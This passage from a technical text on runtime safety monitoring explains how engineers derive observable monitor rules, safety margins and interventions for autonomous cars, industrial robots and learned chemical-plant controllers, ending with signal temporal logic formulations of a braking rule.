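6. Component constraint: the controller must update the status when it starts to brake.
7. Monitored property: if deceleration exceeds a set threshold, the status is not zero.

A program can evaluate only the last line. That line no longer mentions distance because it checks for one cause of the hazard instead of the hazard itself. Other causes, such as the speed controller failing to act on a correct status or the message arriving late, need other rules.

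Gautham and colleagues therefore use three types of monitor. Data monitors check values from sensors and other controllers, network monitors check the timing and integrity of messages, and functional monitors check that a controller behaves correctly given its inputs. They also write down the assumptions behind the rule for each cause. For example, the rule "release the throttle when the status is not zero" assumes that the status is accurate.

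They then injected faults to test the monitors. In one simulation they corrupted the status number, so the car braked and accelerated at the same time. Its distance to the object fell to 1.9 metres, below the required minimum of 2.4. The functional monitor at the braking controller caught the fault well before that. The functional monitor at the speed controller missed it because that controller was responding correctly to a false status, and the network monitor missed it because the false message arrived on time.

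In the other simulation, an attacker's extra messages on the car's internal network delayed the distance and speed data. This time the network monitor reacted first, and a functional monitor at the braking controller detected the problem later. The functional monitor's rule was that the car should be slowing down whenever the time to collision is shorter than the time it needs to stop.

These results give good reason to place monitors close to the causes of a hazard. They are a weak test of the analysis, though, because the team injected faults that its own analysis had predicted. Neither fault was a perception error, although a learned component would be most likely to fail at perception. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate.

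A monitor can also miss a hazard because it observes the wrong part of the system. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected random faults into a vehicle's mission planning. Two monitors designed for local driving risks, one of them a Simplex design, responded well to possible collisions but detected none of the missions that had become impossible to complete, because they did not check whether the vehicle had passed its checkpoints, entered a restricted region or used up its budget. A monitor that checked these conditions raised the mission success rate from about 0.44 to 0.73.

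### How far is a safe distance?

The simplest case is a stationary obstacle. Write $v$ for the car's speed, $\rho$ for the delay before it starts to brake, $a$ for its deceleration and $e$ for the largest error in the measured distance. The monitor must act before the measured distance falls below

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 6 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 33.3 metres, for a total of 39.3 metres. If the measurement can be off by 2 metres, the limit becomes 41.3 metres.

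On a slippery road, the same car may only be able to decelerate at 3 m/s². Braking then takes 66.7 metres, and the limit rises to 74.7 metres. If the monitor still uses 41.3 metres, it will brake too late. In the worst case, the obstacle is really 39.3 metres away and the car hits it at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). Always using 74.7 metres avoids that crash, but on a dry road the monitor will then intervene more than 30 metres too early every time the car approaches a queue of traffic.

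The rule therefore needs some information about the road. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list many other factors that change the stopping distance. A downhill slope lengthens it, and hot, wet or worn brakes can too. A bend also lengthens it, because the tyres must share their grip between turning and braking. Koopman and colleagues consider a single worst case impractical, since few people would want to use a car that always kept the distance it needs on an icy hill. They propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, each with its own fixed limits. Engineers can then try to prove the rule safe within each region, though it remains uncertain whether the car has picked the right one.

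Adding context to a rule means that the monitor has to observe that context too, possibly from another learned component's output. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a following-distance rule in which a learned model estimates the road friction under the car ahead. The dangerous error is an underestimate, because the stopping distance calculated for the car ahead is then too long and the rule lets the following car get too close. For the following car's own friction, the dangerous error is an overestimate, so an error limit for friction has to specify a direction as well as a size.

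The formula can also be wrong. A widely used one comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe driving that Intel's Mobileye published in 2017. It compares where the two vehicles would stop, and Koopman and colleagues noticed that this overlooks collisions before they stop. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second can brake at 8 m/s², and a lorry ahead at 20 metres per second can only brake at 3 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the car stops in 56 metres and the lorry in 67, so the formula requires no gap. But the car gains 10 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so it will hit the lorry if it starts less than 10 metres behind. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases.

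### When the detector supplies the distance

Suppose the obstacle is a pedestrian, and the distance comes from the same camera-based detector that the monitor is supposed to check. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the monitor receives the distance to the next object, perhaps a parked car 90 metres away. That is more than 41.3 metres, so the rule is satisfied and the car drives on. The monitor at Gautham's speed controller had the same problem, because it relied on a false status.

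*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives an example, a monitor for a pedestrian detector in the driving simulator CARLA. Once the detector has classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, the monitor's rule requires it to keep recognising that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent.

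The rule only applies once the detector has recognised the pedestrian. In one scenario, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, and the monitor raised the alarm because a person it had been tracking had vanished at close range. If the detector had never recognised that person, the monitor would have had nothing to track. Yang and Wang also defined failures as violations of the rule that the monitor checks. The result of 29 out of 31 therefore does not estimate how many missed pedestrians the monitor would catch on a road.

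In both missed failures, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must not output "statue" when the object is a pedestrian. The rule works in a simulator, which records what every object is, but a monitor on the road has no such record. If it did, it could compare every label with the truth and would not need a separate rule about statues.

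### Evidence from outside the detector

The monitor needs some evidence that does not fail along with the detector. Engineers have four main options:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A second sensor, such as radar or lidar | An object the camera missed, a phantom, or a wrong distance | An object that both sensors miss; which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong |
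| Physical plausibility | A pedestrian who jumps ten metres between two images | A missed pedestrian, or a wrong position that is still plausible |
| Consistency over time | An object that vanishes, flickers or changes its label | An object the detector never found, or the same mistake in every image |
| Map and vehicle data | A wrong estimate of the car's own position or speed; a road outside the operational design domain | A pedestrian, who is not on any map |

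Plausibility and consistency checks need little extra computation because they reuse the detector's output, but for the same reason they can catch little when that output is empty. Map and vehicle data worked well for the taxiing aircraft, but only the second sensor helps when the camera has never detected the pedestrian.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tried this on a Volkswagen ID.3, with one neural network for camera images and another for lidar. The two sensors have different ranges and fields of view, so comparing every object would produce constant harmless mismatches. The monitor therefore compares only objects inside a "safe zone" around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. It raises an alarm if the two networks disagree about an object's class, distance or size by more than a tolerance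 derived from the hazard analysis and risk assessment.

In a car park, the team attached a poster of a car to a box and put the box on the road. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network found no vehicle. When the poster entered the safe zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop.

Stopping was sensible here whichever network was right, because there was a box in the way. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, it would matter a great deal which network to believe, and comparing two networks can't show which one is right. The design calls for a majority vote, which needs at least three sources. The test was also only a qualitative demonstration. Aslam and colleagues report no error rates and had not yet tested the switch to a simpler fallback for perception.

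Agreement between sources is not proof that they are right, because several of them can be wrong in the same way. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) identifies this as the main difficulty in detecting faults by comparison. If two networks use the same camera, a dirty lens affects both. A camera network and a lidar network trained on data from the same drives might both miss a person lying on the road. Engineers therefore have to check whether sources share training data, calibration, a power supply or a clock before they call them independent.

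Comparing outputs is still often the best option. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* notes that engineers can rarely measure whether a perception module is failing, but they can test whether its output is plausible and consistent with other outputs. It also shows that the number of faults a monitor can reliably identify depends on the system's redundancy.

### Measuring a quantity or assuming the worst

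If engineers can't observe a quantity reliably, they can sometimes assume its worst-case value. In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020) make this choice explicit for two trucks driving close together to save fuel. A person drives the leading truck, and an automated system controls the follower's speed.

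The team starts with the RSS formula for a safe following distance:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \max\left(0,\; v_F\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_F\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + \rho a_F)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L}\right)$$

Here $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and $\rho$ is the follower's reaction time. The formula assumes that the follower accelerates at $a_F$ until it reacts and then brakes at $b_F$ or more, while the leader brakes at $b_L$ or less. The hazard exists whenever the actual distance is smaller than $d_{\text{safe}}$.

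Reich and colleagues then use fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes, to find out how the system could violate this distance. For example, it might underestimate the follower's braking distance or overestimate the leader's. The team measures both speeds with reliable monitors and sets every other quantity in the formula to its worst-case value. For instance, they assume that the leader never brakes harder than 9.81 m/s², the acceleration of gravity.

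Worst-case assumptions can also be wrong. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than the assumed maximum, but some on public roads probably can, and new tyres or brakes can raise a vehicle's limit. A heavy truck is unlikely to exceed the assumed maximum, but the team would need to reconsider the number before letting its system follow a sports car.

The results go into a digital dependability identity, a machine-readable record that links each safety claim to the analyses and evidence behind it. Each truck carries a reduced version that it can evaluate on the road, in the form of conditional safety certificates. These guarantee a certain level of safety as long as certain conditions hold:

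| Conditions | What the trucks may do |
|---|---|
| Communication delay under 300 milliseconds, follower's speed measurement healthy, leader's speed accurate to 2 km/h | Drive at a small distance |
| As above, but leader's speed accurate only to 4 km/h | Drive at a larger distance |
| Anything worse | Stop driving as a platoon |

The leader can guarantee a speed accuracy of 2 km/h only while two separate measurements work, one from its wheels and one from its engine. If the wheel measurement fails, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 4 km/h and the follower adjusts. The effect on braking distance is fairly small. At 80 km/h, overestimating the leader's speed by 2 km/h makes its calculated braking distance about 1.2 metres too long, and an error of 4 km/h makes it about 2.5 metres too long. By comparison, the follower travels 6.7 metres in 300 milliseconds.

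The method suits wheel sensors better than neural networks. According to *WAP* (2021), which describes the certificates, any analysis that gives a yes-or-no result while the system runs can serve as evidence. A monitor can give a clear result for whether a speed sensor is healthy, but seldom for whether a detector has found every pedestrian. Reich and colleagues leave reasoning about uncertain perception to future work.

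Other methods start from different analyses. Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher (2022), in *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, add observable events to trees that cover both deliberate attacks and accidental faults, and derive the monitored properties from the tree's structure. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* derives its rules from a hazard and risk analysis that considers the vehicle's operating mode and surroundings, so the rules include this context.

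Some recent work tries to automate this step or avoid it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that large AI models could translate requirements and verification results into candidate rules. This might save a lot of drafting, but an engineer would still have to check that each signal exists and doesn't come from the monitored component. *EvoEye* (2026) instead trains a monitor on the messages that a car's perception, prediction, planning and control modules exchange. The monitor can detect risky combinations that no single safety indicator captures. But it learns about the road only through those modules, and a pedestrian whom perception has missed may not affect their messages.

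### Quantities that nobody can observe on board

Assuming the worst works for brakes but not for missed pedestrians, because a car that always assumed an undetected person was ahead would never move. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) give the example of safety engineers who would like to monitor the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian at a crossing, which nobody can measure directly while the car is driving. The engineers who built the detector can offer substitutes. One is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. Others are the time of day, the weather and the car's speed, which all affect how well perception works. These substitutes are useful but indirect. For example, every network in an ensemble can make the same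 mistake.

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives two limits for a car's perception system from the hazard of leaving the lane. The limits look similar, but a monitor can observe only the second. The study considers a car 1.8 metres wide travelling at 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide. The first limit is that the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images. The second is that when the system loses sight of the lane markings, it must not extrapolate from earlier ones for more than 0.94 seconds, in which time the car travels 29 metres.

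A simple timer can check the limit on extrapolation. Checking the limit on position error is harder, because calculating the error requires the car's true position. Engineers can get that on a test track with an accurate reference system, but an ordinary car doesn't have one. The timer can't replace this check. If the network mistakes a crack in the road for a lane marking, the system isn't extrapolating, so the timer never starts.

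Sometimes the missing information turns up later. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) derive monitors from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. For each claim in the safety case, they ask what could happen in operation to make it false. For the claim that the detector meets its requirement, they count missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the whole fleet, and the monitor triggers when the rate is 10 percent higher than in testing. Someone still has to discover the misses, but the count can show that the safety case is no longer valid. The method also produces checks that a car can run by itself, such as whether the lidar is sending data and whether the software version is an approved one.

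Other hazards are hard to turn into a rule because their terms are hard to define. Hawkins and Shahbeigi describe "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can fully specify, and expect runtime monitoring to help fill the gaps left by incomplete specifications. Monitoring can fill them only partly, because a rule about pedestrians also needs a definition. A rule about any solid object in the car's path avoids this problem and is often good enough for braking.

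Schubert and colleagues recommend keeping a shared log of everything the team wants to measure, with a description, a range of values, a unit and the uncertainty of each entry. If the car's architecture can't deliver a signal, the team has to reassess that entry. They applied the process in a German research project with around 40 institutions, but did not achieve fully traceable documentation, and they left the choice of thresholds out of scope. For a monitor, the log should also state where each quantity can be observed:

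| Quantity | Where engineers can observe it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent extrapolating lane markings | On board, immediately | The signal and its limit |
| Probability of missing a pedestrian | On board, through substitutes | Evidence that the substitute really rises when the detector misses people |
| Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles | Across the fleet, afterwards | Who identifies the misses, how often, and what triggers a response |
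| Error in the estimated sideways position | In tests with a reference system | The test results and the conditions they cover |
| A pedestrian whom every sensor misses | Nowhere during operation | The reason, and the protection that replaces the monitor |

Teams should fill in this table early. Schubert and colleagues point out that engineers have to select sensors and interfaces early in the design, and adding a radar is much easier then than after the car has been built.

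## Setting safety margins and choosing what the monitor does

After choosing a condition the monitor can observe, engineers must decide how early the monitor should act and what it should do. Industrial robots are a good example of both decisions because a standard prescribes how to calculate the safety margin, and every unnecessary stop reduces output.

### The distance between a person and a robot

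Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot arm work near people without a fence. Sensors track the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that person gets too close. The formula for the minimum distance appeared in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 moved the formula into a binding annex. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can only validate a particular application. For example, the same arm may need a longer distance when it moves faster or carries a heavier load.

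The distance is a sum of six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before its brakes act, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or foot that enters the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

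Take a hypothetical arm that moves towards a person at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes to a standstill in another 0.4. It travels 0.05 metres before braking and 0.10 metres while braking. The person approaches at 1.6 metres per second for the full half second, which adds 0.80 metres. With 0.15 metres for the three allowances, the result is

$$S_p = 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.10 \text{ m}$$

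The person's walking accounts for almost three quarters of this distance, so stopping the robot sooner shortens it most. At half the speed with the same brakes, the arm stops in 0.3 seconds and the required distance falls to 0.68 metres.

The calculated distance depends heavily on the assumed approach speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates about 0.35 metres for a small robot arm, assuming a person approaches at 0.8 metres per second. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the standard ISO 13855 sets 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. At 2.0 metres per second, the same calculation gives 0.63 metres.

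Brakes and sensors can also get worse in service. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s², and the sensing allowance grows by 0.10 metres. The required distance rises from about 1.90 metres to 2.86 metres, with the weaker brakes causing 0.70 metres of the increase. A person standing 2.0 metres away is just outside the original limit but 0.86 metres inside the new one.

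If a neural network locates the person, its processing time counts towards the reaction time and its position error towards $Z_d$. No value of $Z_d$ protects a person whom the network fails to detect. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the calculation has to use validated worst-case processing times. But it leaves out the braking distance $S_s$ because its framework aims to avoid stopping the robot. This is a weak reason, since the margin exists for when the robot does have to stop.

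### What a larger margin costs

Suppose people walk past a robot 60 times an hour, their closest distances are spread evenly between 0 and 3 metres, and each stop lasts ten seconds. With a required distance of 1.10 metres, the robot stops 22 times an hour and loses 6 percent of its working time. At 2.20 metres it stops 44 times and loses 12 percent, and at 2.86 metres it stops 57 times and loses 16 percent. The lost time can create a safety problem if it leads staff to bypass the monitor.

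A smaller field around the robot also has a drawback, because the robot must move more slowly to be able to stop within it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, looked for the best compromise in two working factory cells. Their camera recorded where people walked over several shifts. Software then replayed those paths against each permissible field, counted the stops each would have caused, and recommended the field with the lowest total loss from stops and slower movement.

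In one cell this reduced the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells. Two cells are too few to show what other factories would gain. The team's way of using its neural network is more widely applicable. The network only estimates where people have been, a safety engineer reviews the recommendation, and a conventional laser scanner still does the monitoring. A wrong estimate can make the recommendation less productive, but every candidate field already satisfies the distance formula.

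*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences in a simulation. With a standard monitor, which assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot, an arm completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place task in 15,000 seconds. With a controller that uses the person's measured acceleration to predict their distance from the robot, and can slow the arm or bend its path, it completed 789.

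The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the better prediction, because the response changed as well. Parma and colleagues' test on a real robot shows that their mathematical guarantee of safety depends on the method's assumptions. When the person moved quickly, the arm sometimes kept moving towards them inside the minimum distance because it couldn't reverse fast enough. The researchers suggest a larger allowance $C$, which would reduce the gain.

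### Searching for rules with SMOF

The separation formula deals with one hazard and one response. A mobile robot may have a dozen hazards and several possible responses to each, and a response that prevents one hazard can make the robot useless or create another hazard. The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, uses a computer search to choose the responses. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes the method and its results on two industrial robots.

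The analysis starts with HAZOP-UML, which applies the guide words of a HAZOP to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing systems. The diagrams show each task as a series of messages between people and the robot, with conditions that should hold before, during and after it. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives the example of a robotic walker that helps patients stand up. One condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. The task has nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each gives 54 deviations to consider. Guiochet acknowledges that the method does not find every hazard.

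Engineers then rewrite each hazard that the monitor can address as a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold. States that violate the invariant are catastrophic, and the states one step away from them are warning states, which form the safety margin. SMOF does not calculate how wide the margin should be, so engineers must work that out from the machine's dynamics and the monitor's delays, as in the separation example.

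The engineers also list the available interventions. Each has an effect, such as "the speed does not increase", and preconditions that must hold for the effect to be guaranteed. For example, the brakes may work in time only if the speed has just entered the margin.

The search assigns interventions to warning states and tests each combination with NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that examines every state a model can reach. An acceptable set of rules must be safe, meaning that no catastrophic state is reachable, and permissive, which by default means that all non-catastrophic states stay reachable from one another.

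The model leaves out the robot's main controller and allows any physically possible change, so the rules also hold for a learned controller, as in the Simplex architecture. But they depend on the assumption that a quantity such as speed can't cross the whole margin between two checks.

### An arm that must stay folded at speed

One of the two robots, made by the German company Kuka, is a mobile platform with an arm that carries boxes around a factory. One invariant is that the arm must not be extended while the platform moves faster than a set maximum. The monitor observes whether the speed is low, within the margin or above the maximum, and whether the arm is folded or extended. This gives six states, of which one is catastrophic: speed above the maximum with the arm extended.

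At first the monitor could only brake. Braking whenever the speed enters the margin is safe, but then the platform can never exceed the maximum, even with its arm folded. The search therefore found no acceptable solution. The team added a second intervention that blocks the arm from extending and works only if the arm is still folded. The search then found exactly one solution:

| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
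|---|---|---|
| Low | No action | No action |
| Within the margin | Block the arm | Brake |
| Above the maximum | Block the arm | Catastrophic, now unreachable |

The two interventions depend on each other. If the arm could extend while the speed was already in the margin, the platform might be just below the maximum speed and the brakes would act too late. Because the monitor blocks the arm from extending in the margin, it has to brake only when the speed has just risen from low, which is the precondition for using the brakes.

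Adding an intervention can be expensive because it needs reliable hardware or software. Masson points out that the robot may never need to exceed the maximum speed to do its job. If so, the engineers could drop that requirement and accept the version that only brakes.

### Where the search found no solution

The second robot, from the French company Sterela, drives along airport runways at night and measures the brightness of the lamps. The team considered 1,623 deviations, of which 97 had harmful effects, and condensed these into ten hazards. The monitor could address four of the hazards. Operating rules covered five, such as a plane landing on the runway during the work, and the mechanical design covered the last. For the Kuka robot, *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) lists 100 deviations with harmful effects and 13 invariants, seven of which the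 monitor could handle.

Masson's thesis examines six invariants in detail, and the search found no acceptable solution for four of them at the first attempt:

| Invariant | First result | Final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sterela: stay below the maximum speed | Solved | Brake within the margin |
| Sterela: do not move without communication | Solved | Stop when communication fails |
| Sterela: stay out of prohibited zones | Safe but not permissive | Accept a stop from which the robot cannot recover by itself |
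| Sterela: do not hit obstacles | Safe but not permissive | Add a sensor and an intervention that limits turns |
| Kuka: keep the arm folded at high speed | Safe but not permissive | Add an intervention that blocks the arm |
| Kuka: do not tilt a box too far | No safe solution | Allow tilting in the storage area, or lock the gripper |

The obstacle rule was the hardest. The Sterela robot has to pass its light sensor directly over the lamps, so it couldn't do its job if a rule stopped it near every obstacle. The team added a laser scanner that distinguishes low lamps from taller objects, and an intervention that prevents the robot from turning further towards the lamps. With one simplified obstacle, the model had 16 warning states and the search found one solution. With several obstacles, the model had 94 warning states, which was too many for the search, so the engineers wrote the rule by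 hand and used NuSMV to confirm that it was safe and permissive.

Weakening the invariant is a less desirable option, which the boxed example illustrates. The original monitor could not prevent the robot from picking up a box with its gripper already tilted, so the team first weakened the invariant to allow tilting in the storage area. Kuka considered this acceptable because parts would fall from a low height there. Locking the gripper instead preserved the original invariant and is clearly better if the robot can have a reliable lock.

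A failed search is still useful if it comes early enough to change the design. However, the default permissiveness test is very strict, and LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* identifies it as a frequent cause of failed searches. Later versions of the tool let engineers specify which functions the robot needs, find out which of them a rule blocks, and get suggestions for new interventions.

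Rules that work separately can also conflict when combined. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car ahead and another to accelerate when the car behind is too close. SMOF therefore checks all the rules together at the end, and the four Sterela rules passed this check.

### Stop, limit, replace or hand over

The interventions in these examples belong to a wider set of options, each of which has its own preconditions:

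| Intervention | Example | What it requires | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt the robot at the edge of a prohibited zone | A standstill that is safe and reachable in time | The machine stays in a dangerous place |
| Limit | Cap the speed or block the arm | A limit that removes the hazard and leaves the task possible | The limit comes too late for a hazard that is already developing |
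| Replace the command | Steer around the person | A replacement that is safe in this situation | The new path leads to another hazard |
| Hand over | Let an operator take remote control | An operator who is available, informed and fast enough | Nobody is in control during the change |

Stopping is the most common choice because it is simple and usually easy to verify. But Masson cites research showing that most accidents between people and robots involve crushing a person against an object. A robot that stops at that moment keeps the person trapped, so releasing the pressure or backing away may be better. A walking humanoid also needs working balance control to stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on the balance controller and on where the robot is in its stride.

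Limiting keeps more of the function. For example, the speed can fall gradually as a person approaches, so many encounters never lead to a full stop.

Replacing a command leaves even more freedom but is harder to verify. One of the two controllers that Parma and colleagues tested completed 994 rounds, more than any other, by moving out of the person's way. However, it reached only 63 percent of its target points, and its detours took it into the operator's workspace. The second, which completed 789 rounds, had to stay within a narrow tube around its planned path and reached 93 percent of its target points. If no safe command exists, it falls back on braking as hard as it can. Masson describes a helicopter system that responds to an emergency by choosing from a library of trajectories calculated in advance instead of generating a new manoeuvre.

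Handing control to an operator is the response that depends most on circumstances. The *SUCCESS* project (2020), in which Mälardalen University and Volvo Construction Equipment studied self-driving haulers in quarries, treats the switch between automatic and remote control as a possible hazard in itself. An operator may take over a moving machine without knowing its speed or what is behind it. A sensible rule would have the monitor slow the machine before the handover and stay active until the operator confirms control.

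Engineers can also combine interventions. Masson describes a design that tries a gentle stop first, then a hard one if the system is still unsafe. The gentle stop runs inside the main controller, so it may be unavailable if that controller has failed. The margin then has to include the time spent waiting for the gentle stop.

### Learned controllers in chemical plants

Switching everything off can be especially dangerous in a chemical plant. A reaction that gives off heat continues after the pumps stop, and without cooling the temperature may rise until the vessel bursts. A safe response would shut off the feed but keep the cooling and stirring running. Engineers therefore define a safe state for each valve and pump separately.

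Several layers can restrict a learned controller in such a plant. The controller sends its valve settings to the distributed control system, the plant's ordinary computer control, which can limit how far and how fast each setting changes. Interlocks are fixed rules that force or block an action, such as closing the steam valve when the liquid level is too low. The layer above these is a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state. It has its own sensors, logic and valves so that it still works when the ordinary control fails, and the learned controller must have no way to override it.

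The margin is calculated the same way as for the robot. Suppose a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, becomes dangerous at a pressure of 6.0 bar. The pressure can rise by 0.05 bar per second, so it can rise by 0.40 bar in the eight seconds the safety system needs to detect the problem and close the steam valve. Heat already in the column adds another 0.30 bar, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.10 bar. The system therefore has to act at 5.2 bar. A learned controller that normally runs the column at 5.1 bar would cause frequent shutdowns, so the engineers also have to limit its pressure settings to well below 5.2 bar.

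The best-documented deployments use a reinforcement learning algorithm that the Japanese automation company Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Weetch's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* reports that it ran part of a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. Staff had previously set the valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't manage the process. According to AIChE's *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, the algorithm later controlled a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant for nearly a year, and the company officially adopted it in March 2023.

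The team trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data rather than by trial and error on the real column, and engineers then checked its actions for safety (Control Global, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*). Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports about 30 training trials, followed by tests on historical and live data. Before the controller took over, the plant's technical team confirmed that it worked correctly with the safety and alarm systems. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes the same kind of controller, which controls the process directly and is connected to the plant's control system and interlocks.

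The same layers work for cooling a building. A chiller's built-in cut-out can shut it down before the water freezes, whatever temperature a learned controller has set.

Nearly a year of operation is good evidence that the controller can do the job, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. Even a full year without a dangerous event would be statistically compatible with an average of up to three a year. Long operation also makes it harder to hand control back to the operators, who will gradually lose practice if they no longer set the valves by hand.

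A learned controller can make a plant less safe by causing it to need its safety system more often. Suppose the safety system fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it. If the plant needs it once every ten years, the system fails when needed about once every 1,000 years. If the learned controller saves energy by running closer to the limit, so that the plant needs the safety system once a year, the system fails when needed about once every 100 years, even though nobody has changed it. Engineers who put a learned controller into a plant should therefore count how often the interlocks and the safety system act, and compare that rate with the one they assumed in the design.

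## Writing rules in a formal language

Once engineers have settled the condition, the margin and the response, they usually have an English sentence, which can describe several different rules even if the whole team agrees on it. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." This may mean that a robot must always avoid A, or that it must avoid A only when heading for C and can drive through A to reach B. The team's software lists both readings and scores how plausible each is as English. The looser reading, which could endanger people working in A, scored 68 percent.

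*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a sentence has several meanings, from vagueness, where it leaves something out. The rule "If the gap is too small, braking begins within 0.3 seconds" has both problems. "Too small" is vague because it gives no number. "Within 0.3 seconds" is ambiguous because the time could run from the moment the gap first becomes too small or from every moment at which it is too small. "Braking begins" could refer to the command, the brake pressure or the car's deceleration.

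In a formal language every symbol has one exact meaning, so an engineer has to answer these questions before a computer can evaluate the rule. Using a formal language does not help the engineer answer them correctly.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common choice for machines with measured quantities. Its basic statements are predicates, which compare a signal with a number and are true or false at each instant, such as "the gap is at least 42 metres". Engineers combine them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and with operators for time:

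- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds at every instant from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now.
- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ holds at some instant in that interval.
- $\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds at some instant in that interval, and $\varphi$ holds until then.

For the braking rule, write $g$ for the gap in metres and $b$ for the deceleration in m/s². The earlier calculation for a car at 72 km/h on a dry road gave a limit of 41.3 metres, assuming that the car brakes at 6 m/s² after at most 0.3 seconds. With the limit rounded up to 42 metres, the rule becomes

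$$G\big((g < 42) \rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.3]}(b \ge 6)\big)$$

At every instant, if the gap is below 42 metres, the deceleration must reach 6 m/s² at some point in the next 0.3 seconds.

STL can also measure how comfortably a system satisfies a rule. This number, the robustness, is positive when the rule holds and negative when the system violates it, so it works as a signed distance from violation. Fushimi and colleagues set out the standard definitions. The robustness of a predicate is the signal's distance from the threshold. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval and "eventually" takes the largest. Since "if p then q" is equivalent to "not p, or q", the robustness of the braking rule is

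$$\rho = \min_{t}\;\max\Big(g(t)-42,\;\max_{t' \in [t,\,t+0.3]}\big(b(t')-6\big)\Big)$$

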